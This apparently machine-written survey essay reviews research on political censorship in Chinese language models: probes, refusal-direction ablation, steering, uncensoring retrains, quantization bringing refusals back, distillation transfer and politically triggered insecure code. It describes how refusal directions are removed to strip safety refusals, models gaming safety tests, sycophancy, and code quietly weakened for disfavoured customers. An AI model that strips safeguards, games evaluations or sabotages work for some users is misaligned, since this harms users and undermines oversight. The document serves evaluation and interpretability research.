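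Asked about Tiananmen, Qwen3-8B described Pearl Harbor. Asked about the Hundred Flowers campaign, Mao's brief invitation in the 1950s to criticise the Party, it described Waterloo. Of 96 answers, 39% were about the wrong event, 20% gave the wrong date, 19% were garbled and 1% were accurate. Frank's headline figure of 72% for false answers seems to include vague filler. When Frank instead removed a direction associated with refusing harmful requests, none of the 48 answers named a wrong event, though 35% were still refusals.

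Frank concludes that Qwen3-8B stores its knowledge of these events together with the signal to censor them. But subtracting the direction may instead have erased the subject, because an average over questions about Tiananmen includes whatever those questions share, such as China, students and 1989. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) suppressed a different internal pattern in Qwen3-8B, and the model gave a more truthful answer about Tiananmen. This supports the second explanation, since the facts were evidently still in the model and a more selective change could leave them intact.

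Qwen3-Next-80B, a larger Qwen model, also retained knowledge of a subject it refused to discuss. According to *Refusal Steering* (2025), it refused to say what young Chinese people think of their political system until researchers altered its internal activity. It then gave a balanced answer rather than an anti-Chinese one.

### Political refusals and safety refusals

A developer might build political censorship from the same parts that make a model refuse to help build a bomb. To test this, Frank measured the cosine between the political direction and the direction for harmful requests. The cosine is 1 when two directions are identical and 0 when they are at right angles.

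The first estimate of the safety direction used only eight pairs of harmful and harmless prompts, and it was badly wrong. For Yi-1.5-9B, from the Chinese company 01.AI, the cosine was 0.83 with eight pairs and 0.06 with 120. For Qwen3-8B, it reached 0.45 with eight pairs but never exceeded 0.06 with 120. The error went the other way for GLM-4, whose cosine was −0.11 with eight pairs and 0.93 with 120. None of the other four models showed a close link with 120 pairs.

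That link depended on which political prompts Frank used. When he replaced his narrow set with a broader one, GLM-4's cosine fell from 0.93 to 0.16, with a 95% interval from −0.16 to 0.30. He recommends at least 60 to 90 prompt pairs for estimating a safety direction, but he still used 24 for his political directions, and GLM-4's political direction changed considerably when he resampled those prompts.

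A cosine near zero is weaker evidence of separate mechanisms than it may seem. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine with a magnitude of about 1/√4,096, or 0.016, so almost any two are nearly at right angles. Directions at right angles can still affect the same behaviour later in the computation. Frank reports that removing Qwen3-8B's safety direction weakened the model's political censorship, although the cosine between the safety and censorship directions was only about 0.05.

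He also tried Qwen3-8B's political direction in GLM-4, where refusals went from five of 48 to four. Separately trained models don't order their internal numbers the same way, so position 1,000 in one is unrelated to position 1,000 in the other. The direction would probably have failed even if both models handled politics the same way, so this result is weak evidence for his conclusion that each company's model handles politics differently.

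### Detection, routing and output

Frank explains his results with three stages: the model detects a sensitive subject, a learned policy routes it towards a kind of response, and the model writes the output. This would explain how models whose probes look alike can produce such different answers.

Probes measured the first stage, and human and automated readers measured the third. Frank infers the second, routing, when changing the model's internal activity alters the response but leaves detection intact. He acknowledges that other internal arrangements could produce the same observations. Qwen3-8B doesn't fit this definition well, because ablation seems to have removed the subject along with the restriction.

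He considers Yi the clearest case of detection without routing, since probes could detect political content in the model even though it refused none of his English questions and only about 6% of his Chinese ones. But he supports this with refusal rates, which his study shows can miss steered answers. He also left Yi out of his main results because of problems with the data.

In *How Alignment Routes*, Frank looked for the parts of Qwen3-8B that do the routing. The model has 1,152 attention heads, small components that carry information from one part of a text to another. He took ten candidates and swapped each one's activity between a sensitive question and a matching ordinary one, then measured the probability the model assigned to the ordinary question's answer. Putting one head's ordinary activity into a sensitive question closed 1.1% of the gap in that probability between the two questions.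 The opposite swap had an effect of 0.3%. These effects are tiny, but none of 10,000 random comparisons matched them. Switching off the same head also reduced the contribution of five of six later heads. Frank concludes that this head helps to trigger a process that many other parts then carry out.

These measurements concern probabilities inside the model. Written answers were much harder to change, and no single head controls censorship. By human readers' count, Phi-4-mini refused all 33 harmful requests in a test before any change, 32 without its trigger head, and 8 after Frank altered ten heads across the model. In Google's Gemma-2-2B, altering a group of heads reduced refusals only from 30 of 30 to 29.

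In the follow-up, Frank also put 120 questions from 15 political categories to Qwen3-8B, and it refused nine, including all eight on Tiananmen. This simpler result may be more informative about Qwen3-8B. A restriction this narrow looks targeted even if we don't know which parts of the model produce it.

### A direction for skipping the reasoning

Cyberey and Evans (2025), in *Steering the CensorShip*, began with ordinary safety refusals. They compared eight models' internal activity on refused and answered prompts, drawn from collections of harmful and harmless instructions. Pushing the activity away from refusal cut Qwen2.5-7B's average chance of refusing one set of harmful requests from 91% to 6%. Pushing it the other way made the model refuse nearly all of a set of harmless requests.

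They then examined three small models that DeepSeek had distilled from R1. Like R1, these models often skipped their written reasoning on subjects that are sensitive in China.

| Distilled model | Skipped reasoning, sensitive | Skipped reasoning, harmful | Refused, sensitive | Refused, harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 60% | 2% | 25% | 7% |
| 7B | 75% | 5% | 32% | 23% |
| 32B | 75% | 3% | 44% | 26% |

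The models seldom skipped their reasoning when they refused harmful requests, which suggests that skipping is not just a part of refusing. On about 44% of the sensitive prompts, the 7B model skipped its reasoning and then answered without refusing, often in line with the Chinese government's position. Cyberey and Evans extracted a separate direction for skipping and used it to restore the reasoning. These results agree with Frank's view that models can detect a sensitive subject and still handle it in different ways, although Frank's direction separates subjects rather than ways of responding, as theirs does.

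These rates are far higher than those in *R1dacted*, which found almost no refusals or stock answers from distilled models on its English questions. The prompts may explain part of the difference, since one of Cyberey and Evans's two sets of sensitive prompts consisted of questions that an older Qwen model had refused. Formatting may matter too, because whether these models reason at all depends on the first characters they write after the opening reasoning marker.

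The altered answers also shouldn't be treated as a model's hidden opinion, because they depend on how strongly the researcher pushes the model towards reasoning. When asked about Taiwan's independence, the 7B model first repeated the One China principle. After a moderate push, it described the question as complex, and after a stronger one, it recognised Taiwan as an independent nation.

### Refusals that go while the stance stays

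Hobbyists remove a refusal direction from open-weight models and publish the altered copies as "uncensored". Ko (2026), in *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased*, compared two such copies with their originals, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next and Bolt, from the American company NVIDIA. Ko asked each model whether each statement in 22 opposing pairs was true. The score runs from −1 (full agreement with Beijing) to +1 (full agreement with the position of Taiwan's government or the documented record of 1989). Ko sits in Taiwan's parliament, and some of the scoring reflects a disputed view of Taiwan's constitution, but this matters little when comparing a model with its altered copy.

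Ko also asked three open questions about 1989 several times each. The original Qwen refused 23 of 27 times, while the altered copy never refused. The score on 1989 rose from about zero for the original to between 0.42 and 0.67 for the altered copy, depending on the language and the Chinese script. The altered copy could also distinguish the statement that the army fired on civilians from its denial, which the original could not do reliably. Yet it still agreed that Taiwan is part of the People's Republic of China, with a probability of 77% to 98%, and used Beijing's official names for the events of 1989 as if they were its own. The altered copy also stores some of its weights more precisely than the original, so the missing direction may not account for every difference.

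In Bolt, removing the direction changed the average score by at most 0.06. The altered copy became more likely to agree with both sides, so asking only one question might have made it look as if its opinion had changed when it hadn't.

Refusal and stance can therefore vary separately. Refusals depended heavily on one direction, but Ko found no comparable direction for the stance. A direction built from statements favourable to Taiwan moved scores on new statements by only 0.04 to 0.06. Four sentences of instructions raised the altered Qwen's score on Taiwan above 0.9, but they stated the same facts that were being tested. The result therefore shows how readily Qwen follows instructions, not what it would say without them.

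### Comparing Chinese and American models from the inside

Frank, Cyberey and Evans all chose a concept first and then looked for it. Jiralerspong and Bricken tried to find the differences between two models without choosing a concept in advance. They ran Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B on the same text, recorded 100 million matched pieces of activity, and trained a program to rebuild both models' activity from a large dictionary of recurring patterns, called features. The program could use some features for both models but reserved others for only one, which left room for patterns the two did not share. Another language model then described each feature from the text that activated it.

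One of the entries reserved for Qwen was a feature the researchers named "CCP alignment", after the Chinese Communist Party. Qwen normally refused a question about Tiananmen, but it wrote propaganda when they amplified the feature and answered more truthfully when they suppressed it. On 30 test prompts, as rated by Claude Opus 4.1, changing the feature strongly affected Qwen but had almost no effect on Llama.

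Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) reports that amplifying an "American exceptionalism" feature in Llama turned a balanced answer into a claim of American superiority, but suppressing it had no notable effect. Amplification shows that a feature can produce a behaviour, while suppression tests whether the model's usual behaviour depends on it. Qwen's feature passed both tests and Llama's passed only the first, so the two are not equivalent evidence of national bias.

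The researchers retrained the dictionary to see which findings would recur. The broad Chinese feature appeared in all five runs and the American one in four, but narrower features about Taiwan, Hong Kong and Chinese lending abroad appeared in only two or three. The researchers found a similar Chinese feature in a DeepSeek model, but DeepSeek had built that model on Qwen3-8B, so this doesn't independently confirm the finding. Most of the features reserved for one model didn't correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour. Earlier work had led the researchers to expect political features, but they were surprised to find a feature for refusing copyrighted material in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B.

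*The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026) reports a similar split between internal activity and output in a case without state censorship. Tam trained a probe to distinguish Republicans from Democrats using the internal activity of the finished version of Llama 3.1 8B on 190,491 posts by members of the US Congress. Unlike Frank's probe, this one couldn't succeed by fitting arbitrary labels, because it had about 46 examples for each dimension. Tam then gave 84 unfinished sentences to that model and to its pretrained version. The pretrained model continued a sentence about the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, in the foundation's voice, while the finished model described the foundation from the outside and listed its positions.

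The spread of scores along the partisan direction shrank by more than two thirds, but the direction remained, and amplifying it could still produce partisan text. Tam concludes that training cut the link between this structure and the output. The comparison with the pretrained model is uncertain, because Tam fitted the direction to the finished model and acknowledges that the pretrained model's scores may not measure partisanship. Even so, training for neutral answers and training for official ones may both change how a model uses its underlying knowledge without removing it.

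### Where a mechanism came from

Evidence for a targeted constraint is strongest when a researcher can change one pattern of internal activity and alter only the answers on one subject. Qwen's Chinese feature nearly meets this standard. When Jiralerspong and Bricken amplified it on questions about other countries, the model began writing about the Chinese Communist Party. It didn't start praising governments in general, as it should have if the feature represented a general respect for authority.

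This doesn't show who wanted the constraint. Anthropic states that the method cannot determine whether a feature came from a deliberate training decision or from the data. OpenAI presumably meant GPT-OSS to refuse requests for copyrighted text, while Llama may have picked up American exceptionalism from ordinary American writing. Yet the refusal and the exceptionalism both appear in the dictionary as the same kind of feature. Cyberey and Evans argue that safety training and censorship both stop a model from producing what its trainer doesn't want, and that whether people call the result protection or suppression depends on their own values.

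A model's wording is sometimes better evidence of a behavior's origin than the location of the mechanism behind it. When Ko asked in Chinese whether the two versions of Bolt supported Taiwan's independence, they usually replied only that they were language models trained by NVIDIA researchers. Removing the refusal direction didn't remove this reply. Ordinary web text is unlikely to contain such a sentence, so it probably came from NVIDIA's own post-training, though NVIDIA may have written it for questions about the model's identity rather than about Taiwan.

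A tendency may still be a value even if it has a separable mechanism. Jiralerspong and Bricken also took a direction for sycophancy, the habit of flattering and agreeing with users, from Llama and translated it into Qwen's activity, where it produced much the same flattery. Sycophancy can affect answers on any subject, so it could count as a value disposition, though not an admirable one. Researchers can still isolate a direction for it, and an honest model's honesty might have one too.

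An evaluator therefore needs to check what else changes when the pattern is suppressed. After suppressing the political pattern in a model that evades questions about Beijing in 1989, the evaluator could ask about the Kent State shootings or have the model edit a history lesson. If the model was also evasive on these tasks and becomes more candid, the pattern supported a broad tendency to protect governments. If only its answers about China change, the pattern supported a restriction specific to China.

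## What survives retraining, compression and copying

Training a model a little further can also help show how much of the model a restriction involves. If a few thousand new examples stop the model from evading questions about June 1989 but leave its other knowledge and its refusal to help build a bomb unchanged, the restriction looks narrow. If the evasions return after an unrelated change to the weights, or stop only when the model also loses its knowledge of 1989, the restriction seems to involve more of the model.

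A restriction can be easy to remove without being narrow. Safety refusals cover a wide range of harmful requests, yet Cyberey and Evans nearly eliminated them in Qwen2.5-7B by pushing its internal activity in one direction. When removing a restriction damages the model, the cause can be a clumsy method, as it may have been when Frank's alteration made Qwen3-8B confuse Tiananmen with Pearl Harbor.

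### Refusals that returned after compression

To judge whether retraining has removed a model's refusals, an evaluator needs to know what the model refused beforehand. With a fixed list of questions, the evaluator can find only refusals that the list's author already suspected. In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) instead got the topics from the models themselves. They asked a model about a sensitive subject and wrote the opening of its reply so that it would continue with a list of topics. Each new topic became the starting point for another round. To check a topic, they had the model write six requests about it, then submitted those requests without the supplied opening. They counted the topic as forbidden if the model refused at least half.

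The researchers first tried the search on Tulu 3, an open model whose safety training data is public. The search recovered about 83% of the 36 topics in that data, compared with 77% when they asked the model what it wouldn't discuss. The search was more useful on the 70-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek made by training Meta's Llama on R1's answers. It found the topics sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party, which asking the model directly had failed to reveal.

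Perplexity retrained a version of R1 to remove its censorship and published it as R1 1776. Perplexity's own test, which used a fixed set of questions, found no political censorship. Rager and colleagues searched for refused topics in two copies, one with 16-bit weights and one compressed to 8-bit weights to save memory. The compressed copy refused ten groups of topics, and the uncompressed copy refused none of them. When asked about Tiananmen Square, the uncompressed copy reasoned about the question and described the protests. The compressed copy skipped its reasoning and apologised, as R1 does.

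This affected paying customers because Perplexity's API was running the compressed version. A Perplexity engineer confirmed this to the researchers, and the company had fixed the problem by 8 April 2025.

Rounding may explain why the refusals returned. An 8-bit number can take only 256 values, so compression moves each weight to the nearest one available. If these values are a distance *s* apart and retraining shifted a weight by a smaller distance *d*, then:

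chance that the weight rounds to a different value ≈ *d*/*s*

If retraining shifts each weight by a tenth of a rounding step, about nine weights in ten round to the value they would have had without retraining. The rest move a whole step, ten times as far as retraining moved them. The average shift survives, but the individual changes are much coarser, so a finely balanced change in behaviour may be lost. Rager and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

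The return of R1's refusals shows that Perplexity's retraining had left something of the old behaviour in the weights, since compression alone is unlikely to have produced refusals on the same subjects in the same form. It doesn't show that the refusals were deeply rooted, because the retraining may only have been shallow. A narrow restriction that a model learned from thirty examples could return in the same way if the training that hid it was equally light. Rager and colleagues note that their search can't tell whether a developer intended a refusal or the model generalised it from other training.

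### Three modified versions of Qwen

In October and November 2026, three companies published altered Qwen models along with their own measurements of how much censorship they had removed.

| Company | Method | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretic AI | "Targeted weight edit" | 113 questions in Chinese | 86.7% | 3.5% |
| Hirundo | Training to forget a behaviour | Its own 500-question benchmark | 46.6% | 4.0% |
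| Nous Research | Training on chosen answers | 803 prompts in English | 22% | 0.9% |

The starting figures aren't comparable because the companies used different questions and definitions. Interpretic and Nous Research altered Qwen3.8-27B, and Hirundo altered a coding model, Qwen3-Coder-30B.

*Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026), the English edition of anoni.net's review, covers the first two. Interpretic took its questions from Pan and Xu's set and has published no paper or code for its edit. It cautions that a substantive answer may still be wrong, as Frank's altered Qwen shows.

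Hirundo's altered model produced working programs about as often as the original on ten programming tasks. This makes general damage less likely, but it doesn't test historical knowledge. Hirundo also used the model in a separate study of code security. The company wrote the benchmark and sells this kind of repair, and Anoni.net found no outside replication of its result. Neither Hirundo nor Interpretic separated the effects of Qwen's training text from those of its post-training.

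The third model is easier to check, because Nous Research published the weights, the training data and the full test with *Introducing Arete-27B* (2026). The company trained Qwen on answers from Inkling, an American open-weight model. According to *Arete-27B* (2026), a summary on a Korean forum for AI developers, the training made two passes over about 26 million tokens (words or pieces of words) and used no reinforcement learning. Pretraining uses far more text.

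For each prompt, Nous Research took two to four required facts from a published source, and xAI's Grok 4.7 marked whether the answer stated, missed or contradicted each one. Grok had to quote a phrase from the answer before it could classify the answer as propaganda. The average score for facts rose from 2.32 to 2.98 out of 5, so the retraining didn't remove the official line by erasing the model's knowledge of the facts.

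The source of the extra facts is less clear. Qwen may already have known them, as Casademunt and colleagues' experiments would suggest, or it may have learned some from Inkling, which scored 3.96. Nous Research removed training prompts that overlapped the test, but an answer to a different prompt can still contain a useful fact. The scoring also exaggerates some improvements. One contradicted fact reduces the whole answer to zero, so a model that stops denying that fact can gain several points without having learned anything.

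Nous Research says it aimed to reinforce Western values, so it trained in a stance of its own. Its result could therefore come from removing a restriction or from training a second one over the first. An evaluator could distinguish these by asking Arete to assess Western governments and checking whether it has become more candid about them or merely more favourable.

The test was also entirely in English, and Interpretic's political questions were entirely in Chinese, so neither result shows that the censorship is gone in both languages. At 16 bits each, the model's 27 billion weights take up about 54 gigabytes, too much for most home computers, so many users will run a compressed copy. Given what happened to R1 1776, an evaluator should test that copy as well.

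### What a student learns from its teacher

A company can build on a Chinese model in two ways. It can start from the weights, as the coding company Cursor did when it based Composer 2 on one of Moonshot's Kimi models. The new model then begins with any restriction in those weights. Or the company can distil the Chinese model by training a different model on its answers, in which case the second model can pick up a restriction only from those answers.

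A distilled model can most simply pick up a constraint from training answers that contain it. In Rager and colleagues' tests, Meta's Llama-3.3-70B answered questions on all the Chinese political topics that DeepSeek's R1-trained version refused. The two models share a starting point, so the refusals must have come from DeepSeek's training, presumably because the training examples included some of R1's refusals. *R1dacted* found almost no refusals or stock answers in the distilled models, but it used a fixed set of English questions.

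A model can also pick up a trait from data unrelated to that trait, which is called subliminal learning. In an experiment described on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog, a teacher model that preferred owls generated sequences of numbers, and a student model trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too. This worked only when the teacher and student had the same base model.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) traces subliminal learning to a steering vector, a list of numbers added to a model's internal activity. In two open models, one such vector had nearly the same effect as the instruction that gave the teacher its preference. This may explain why it matters that the teacher and student share a base model, since a vector that represents "owls" in one model has no particular meaning in a separately trained one.

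#### A study that found no inheritance

In *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher*, Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla (2026) trained OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B on financial reasoning by DeepSeek V4 Flash. The trained model's political answers remained comparable to those of the original model. A Swedish article about this research, *Kinesisk censur läcker in i amerikansk AI* (Staunstrup, August 2026), reported the opposite, that a model trained only on a Chinese model's answers can inherit Chinese censorship.

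Yu and colleagues at the San Francisco lab CTGT wrote 152 pairs of questions. In each pair, one question concerned something sensitive in China and the other a similar event elsewhere. They paired Tiananmen with the 1980 killings in Gwangju, South Korea, for example, and a freeze on bank deposits in Henan with one in Cyprus. Half the pairs covered core political subjects, and the rest economic events with political weight. Four models from different American companies scored each answer for censorship from 0 to 100, and the researchers averaged the scores. They ran DeepSeek's weights on their own machines so that other companies' filters wouldn't affect the results.

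The table gives the results for the 76 political pairs. As a control, the researchers also trained a copy of GPT-OSS on its own corrected reasoning.

| Model | China questions | Matched questions | Average gap | Pairs with a positive gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 71.21 | 25.76 | +45.45 | 87% |
| GPT-OSS, original | 15.75 | 15.32 | +0.43 | 43% |
| GPT-OSS, taught by DeepSeek | 14.08 | 15.49 | −1.39 | 49% |
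| GPT-OSS, taught by itself | 15.45 | 15.24 | +0.26 | 54% |

If a model treated both questions in a pair alike, about half the gaps would be positive by chance. With all 152 pairs, that share has a standard deviation of 0.5/√152, or about 4 percentage points. DeepSeek's share was 79%, about seven standard deviations above half, while no version of GPT-OSS exceeded 55%.

DeepSeek's answer about the Great Leap Forward famine listed bad weather and mismanagement as causes and gave no death toll. Its answer about the Soviet famine in Ukraine named Stalin and estimated three to five million dead. Its student model's answer about the Chinese famine listed collectivisation and inflated grain quotas as causes.

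Gorlla, posting as cgorlla in *Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship. Try it* (2026), reports that the judges' scores correlated at 0.948 with 96 human scores. Gorlla acknowledges that the training data contained nothing sensitive about China. Several commenters objected that financial exercises could hardly transmit political censorship, and Gorlla replied that the study was meant to test whether a teacher model's unrelated habits pass to a student model along with a skill.

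That is a reasonable question for a bank to ask, but the owl experiments already gave reason to expect no transfer, because DeepSeek and GPT-OSS have different base models. The result is little evidence about a student that learns from DeepSeek's general conversations, or one that begins as a Chinese model. CTGT plans to try a Chinese teacher with a base such as Qwen. Konig, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) describe a design that would suit this test in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*. They steer a teacher to several strengths, train students only on its harmless answers, and measure how much of the change reaches them.

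Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (2026) points out that CTGT tested only one pairing of models and didn't establish why the censorship failed to transfer. But its headline is misleading, because GPT-OSS never had DeepSeek's restrictions for the training to undo.

#### Inheriting an identity

Some traits do cross between model families. *Model self identification could be subliminally transferred* describes an experiment in which GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet 4 answered 1,000 everyday questions. The experimenters removed every example that named a model or a company and trained open models on the rest. These students often began to identify themselves as GPT or Claude. Unlike number sequences, everyday answers have a recognisable style, and a student's new writing style may lead it to identify as the assistant that writes that way.

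Political restrictions might spread in this way if a model associates them with being a Chinese assistant. There is slight evidence that it does. A commenter on Gorlla's post told DeepSeek V4 Pro in a system prompt that it was Claude, an American model that upholds free speech, and reports that the model then discussed Tiananmen more than half the time. But the prompt also told the model to be truthful, which could have had the same effect on its own. Nobody has yet reported a student that picked up a Chinese model's political restrictions along with its identity from everyday answers.

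### Political text in answers about other countries

CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026) suggests that a company distilling a Chinese model couldn't keep politics out just by dropping every question about China. The Slovak think tank asked four Chinese models (DeepSeek V3.2, Kimi K2.5, Qwen 3.5 and GLM-5) the same 40 questions about each of 37 countries and territories, including Taiwan. Anthropic's Claude scored how far each answer drifted from the country in question towards China. The study didn't test models built on these four, but it shows what their answers could pass on.

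When asked how Australia views the international order, Kimi began with Australia, then praised the leadership of the Chinese Communist Party. On politically sensitive topics in English, it switched to official Chinese messages in about a third of its answers, and DeepSeek did so in about a quarter. The topic mattered more than the country, and questions about food or geography didn't lead to this switch unless they were about Taiwan. Excluding Taiwan, 551 of 5,760 English answers had substantial irrelevant Chinese content, which almost completely replaced the answer in about 68% of these cases.

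Asking in Mandarin made the problem much worse for three of the models. These are the shares of answers with substantial Chinese content on the ten most affected topics.

| Model | English | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 41% | 83% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 35% | 75% |
| GLM-5 | 8% | 62% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 14% | 14% |

Filtering by question alone would keep Kimi's answer about Australia, but a filter that also checks the answers could remove it, because the misplaced text uses stock phrases such as "community with a shared future for mankind".

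CEIAS asked each question once in each language and reached the models through OpenRouter, where hosts may add their own system prompts. Its results therefore can't show whether the downloaded weights would produce the same text. This matters less for a company that collects training answers through OpenRouter, because its student model learns from whatever answers come back. If a host's filter replaces an answer with a stock apology and the company trains on it, the student can learn a restriction that wasn't in the teacher's weights.

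## Whether the stance extends to other settings and tasks

Kimi praised the Communist Party in an answer about Australia, which shows that a political stance can appear where the question didn't call for it. A value disposition should also appear in cases the training didn't target. Evaluators have tested for this by moving political questions into new settings, such as a coding agent, and by giving models tasks with no political content.

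### The same questions in new settings

In October 2026, the model-testing company Vals AI published an unusually wide comparison of settings. As Ozerov describes, it gave Chinese, American and other models hundreds of open-ended questions on sensitive Chinese subjects. The questions were about facts, opinions and what a government ought to do, and Vals AI asked them in English, Russian, Spanish, and both Simplified and Traditional Chinese.

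It then scored the answers for "pro-China lean". An answer has this lean if it agrees with official positions, describes the Chinese government in terms that a Western liberal democrat would consider positive, or sides with government authority on a question of principle. The scale runs from −1 (least pro-China) to +1 (most pro-China), with mixed answers at 0. Readers of the online results can choose whether to count refusals as 0, count them as +1 or exclude them. If a model gave 30 pro-China answers and 20 critical ones and refused the other 50 questions, its average would be 0.10, 0.60 or 0.20, respectively. The choice matters most for DeepSeek's latest model, which often refuses political questions. Other recent Chinese models rarely refuse and often endorse the official position.

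The part of the definition about government authority makes the score harder to interpret. A model whose answers support any government's right to ban disruptive protests would score as pro-China on a question about Beijing, even if it gave the same answer about Paris. Asking each question of principle about several countries would separate general support for government authority from a pro-China stance, as the referent gap does for refusals.

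A developer's country only roughly predicted the results. The main chart, which seems to run from most to least pro-China, begins with six Chinese models, led by DeepSeek R1, and ends with xAI's Grok 4.7. But Xiaomi's MiMo comes below Google's Gemini 4 Argon and two other American models.

Most models, including American ones, were more favourable to China in Simplified Chinese than in English, Russian or Spanish, though the differences were much larger in the Chinese models. Answers in Simplified Chinese were also slightly more pro-China than those in Traditional Chinese. Vals AI first noticed this difference in a multiple-choice test, where it was much larger.

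Ozerov suspected that models use the language of a question to infer how they should answer it. To test this, Vals AI added a system prompt saying that the model was working at a company in the United States, mainland China, Russia, Taiwan or an unspecified place. Some models were more favourable to China when the stated company was in mainland China than when it was in the United States. Mentioning the United States generally reduced the lean. The weights and the question were the same in both cases, so the sentence about the employer must have caused the change.

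The results also changed, sometimes substantially, when Vals AI required a yes or no answer, and the models more often reasoned about what response the test expected. A yes-or-no score may therefore partly measure how well a model guesses what the examiner wants. This problem may be growing, since *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost never noticing tests to nearly matching American models within a few months. Vals AI also found that "decision models", which some companies use to get quick structured outputs instead of paragraphs, assign high probabilities to some pro-China positions.

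Vals AI also ran Chinese models inside two harnesses, software that lets a model act as a coding agent. Refusals, endorsements of official positions and overall lean typically fell. Developers may have trained the restrictions mainly on ordinary chat, making them less reliable elsewhere. But a harness surrounds the question with technical instructions, which may lead the model to respond as it would to a different kind of user. An evaluator could test this second explanation by adding the same instructions to an ordinary chat.

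The routine tasks come closer to testing untargeted cases. In some tasks that touched on politics only indirectly, some models, including OpenAI's latest image model, inserted official Chinese terms implying that Taiwan is part of China. OpenAI has no obvious reason to promote this claim, and its model may have learned the wording from common sources, such as the international standard for country codes, which lists the island as "Taiwan, Province of China". A model can therefore use an official phrase in routine work without a broader tendency to support the Chinese government's positions.

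### A value, a guess about the audience or a rule

A stance that changes with the user's stated country could have several causes. The model may favour China everywhere but express this less openly to Americans. It may tailor its answers to what each audience expects. Or it may have learned a rule to follow the official line for Chinese users and on Chinese subjects. Adding questions about another government would help distinguish these explanations.

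| Explanation | Questions about China, company said to be in China | Questions about Russia, company said to be in Russia |
|---|---|---|
| A stable preference for China | Little change | Little change |
| A guess about the audience | More favourable to China | More favourable to Russia |
| A rule limited to China | More favourable to China | Little change |

Vals AI's questions all related to China, so its results cover only the middle column. They are evidence against a completely stable preference in the models that changed their answers, but they can't show whether those models were guessing or following a rule.

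A test of two American models, described by Fortune (2026), provides some evidence about other countries. Gemini 3 Pro received five requests for flyers about each of several national leaders. It refused three about Xi Jinping, four about Saudi Arabia's Mohammed bin Salman, four about Thailand's king and all five about Cambodia's king. Its reasoning mentioned criminal restrictions or laws against insulting the monarch in nearly all the Thai and Cambodian refusals. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick refused every request about Xi and the two kings, but none about Donald Trump, King Charles or Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan.

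Neither Google nor Meta has a duty to protect Cambodia's king, so these refusals look more like a general tendency to follow local speech laws. But the tendency isn't consistent. Turkey also prosecutes people for insulting its president, yet Llama helped with every flyer about Erdoğan. Llama may have learned less about the Turkish law, or it may respond to a country's reputation rather than its laws.

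A habit of adapting to local rules could itself be a value disposition. Suppose a model follows the official line for companies in China, avoids insulting the king for companies in Thailand and speaks freely for companies in Canada. Its deference to local authority would predict this behaviour, even in countries its developer never considered, whereas its opinion of China would not. An evaluator who tested only China would notice the behaviour but attribute it to the wrong value.

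The China Media Project, a research group, found evidence of a narrower rule in Alibaba's Qwen3. According to CEIAS, the group got the model to state the instructions it was following. For questions about China, these included staying positive, focusing on China's achievements and avoiding negative statements. For questions about the United States, Kenya and Belgium, the instructions were to be neutral and objective. Models can invent explanations of their own behaviour, so Alibaba may not have used these instructions. But they fit Frank's finding that Qwen models follow the party line on China and answer matching questions about Western countries neutrally.

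### Politics in programming tasks

Programming is a useful test because the political detail can be irrelevant to the task. For example, a website needs the same password protection whether its owner is a football club or a Tibetan bank.

The security company CrowdStrike tested this on the downloaded weights of DeepSeek R1, so no filter from DeepSeek could affect the results (*Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers*, 2025). The researchers prepared 50 programming tasks and 121 versions of a system prompt, each describing a different customer or none at all. They sent every combination to the model five times, for a total of 30,250 replies. Another model then rated the security of the code, and it identified vulnerable code correctly in 91% of the 85 samples that a human also checked.

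R1 wrote vulnerable code in 19% of cases when the prompt described no customer, and in 27.2% when it mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet. With 250 replies for each prompt, this difference is a little over two standard errors. That is weak evidence about any single prompt, since about six of the 120 prompts would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance. The pattern across prompts is more convincing because those that worsened the code included mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong, which are subjects that China restricts, rather than a random mixture.

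In 45% of cases, R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong. It often planned the program in its reasoning, sometimes with code fragments, then ended with a standard apology. One plan included the remark that helping the group "might be against policies". The plans show that the model could write the code, and CrowdStrike concludes that the refusal is in the model's weights.

*What's in America's Code?*, a later study by the consulting firm Booz Allen, tested four Chinese models and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The number of vulnerabilities in code from Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder rose by 130% when the prompt mentioned a US federal agency. The number rose by 5% and 20% for two other Chinese models and didn't change for Kimi. The study included 27 versions of the prompt but only 1,016 scored runs. If the runs were split evenly among the five models, each model had fewer than eight per version,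 so the smaller increases could easily be noise.

Booz Allen also asked models for software to help US agencies deal with China, and made matching requests about Russia. It writes that the Chinese models refused every China version and accepted every Russian one. But its chart shows no average refusal rate above 80%, and two of the China requests, including one for an app for the Uyghur diaspora, have no Russian counterpart in its list. The results suggest a restriction specific to China, but a less complete one than Booz Allen claims.

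#### Hirundo's test of Qwen3-Coder

Hirundo, the company that retrained Qwen3-Coder to remove censorship, tested the code itself more strictly. *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing’s Adversaries. We Fixed It* (Luria, 2026) describes how the company asked the original and retrained models to build the same web service, where users sign up, log in and store a secret, changing only the customer named in the system prompt. Each model built 190 apps for a US defence contractor, 190 for a Chinese one, 190 for a Hong Kong democracy group and 380 for neutral customers. A smaller test, with 70 apps for the US contractor and 140 for neutral customers, added an instruction to write secure code.

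Hirundo then attacked the running apps instead of asking another model to judge the code. It recorded whether any attack from a ready-made set worked, and whether a logged-in user could read other users' secrets. SecurityLab (2026), a Russian security news site, reports the results before and after Hirundo's retraining.

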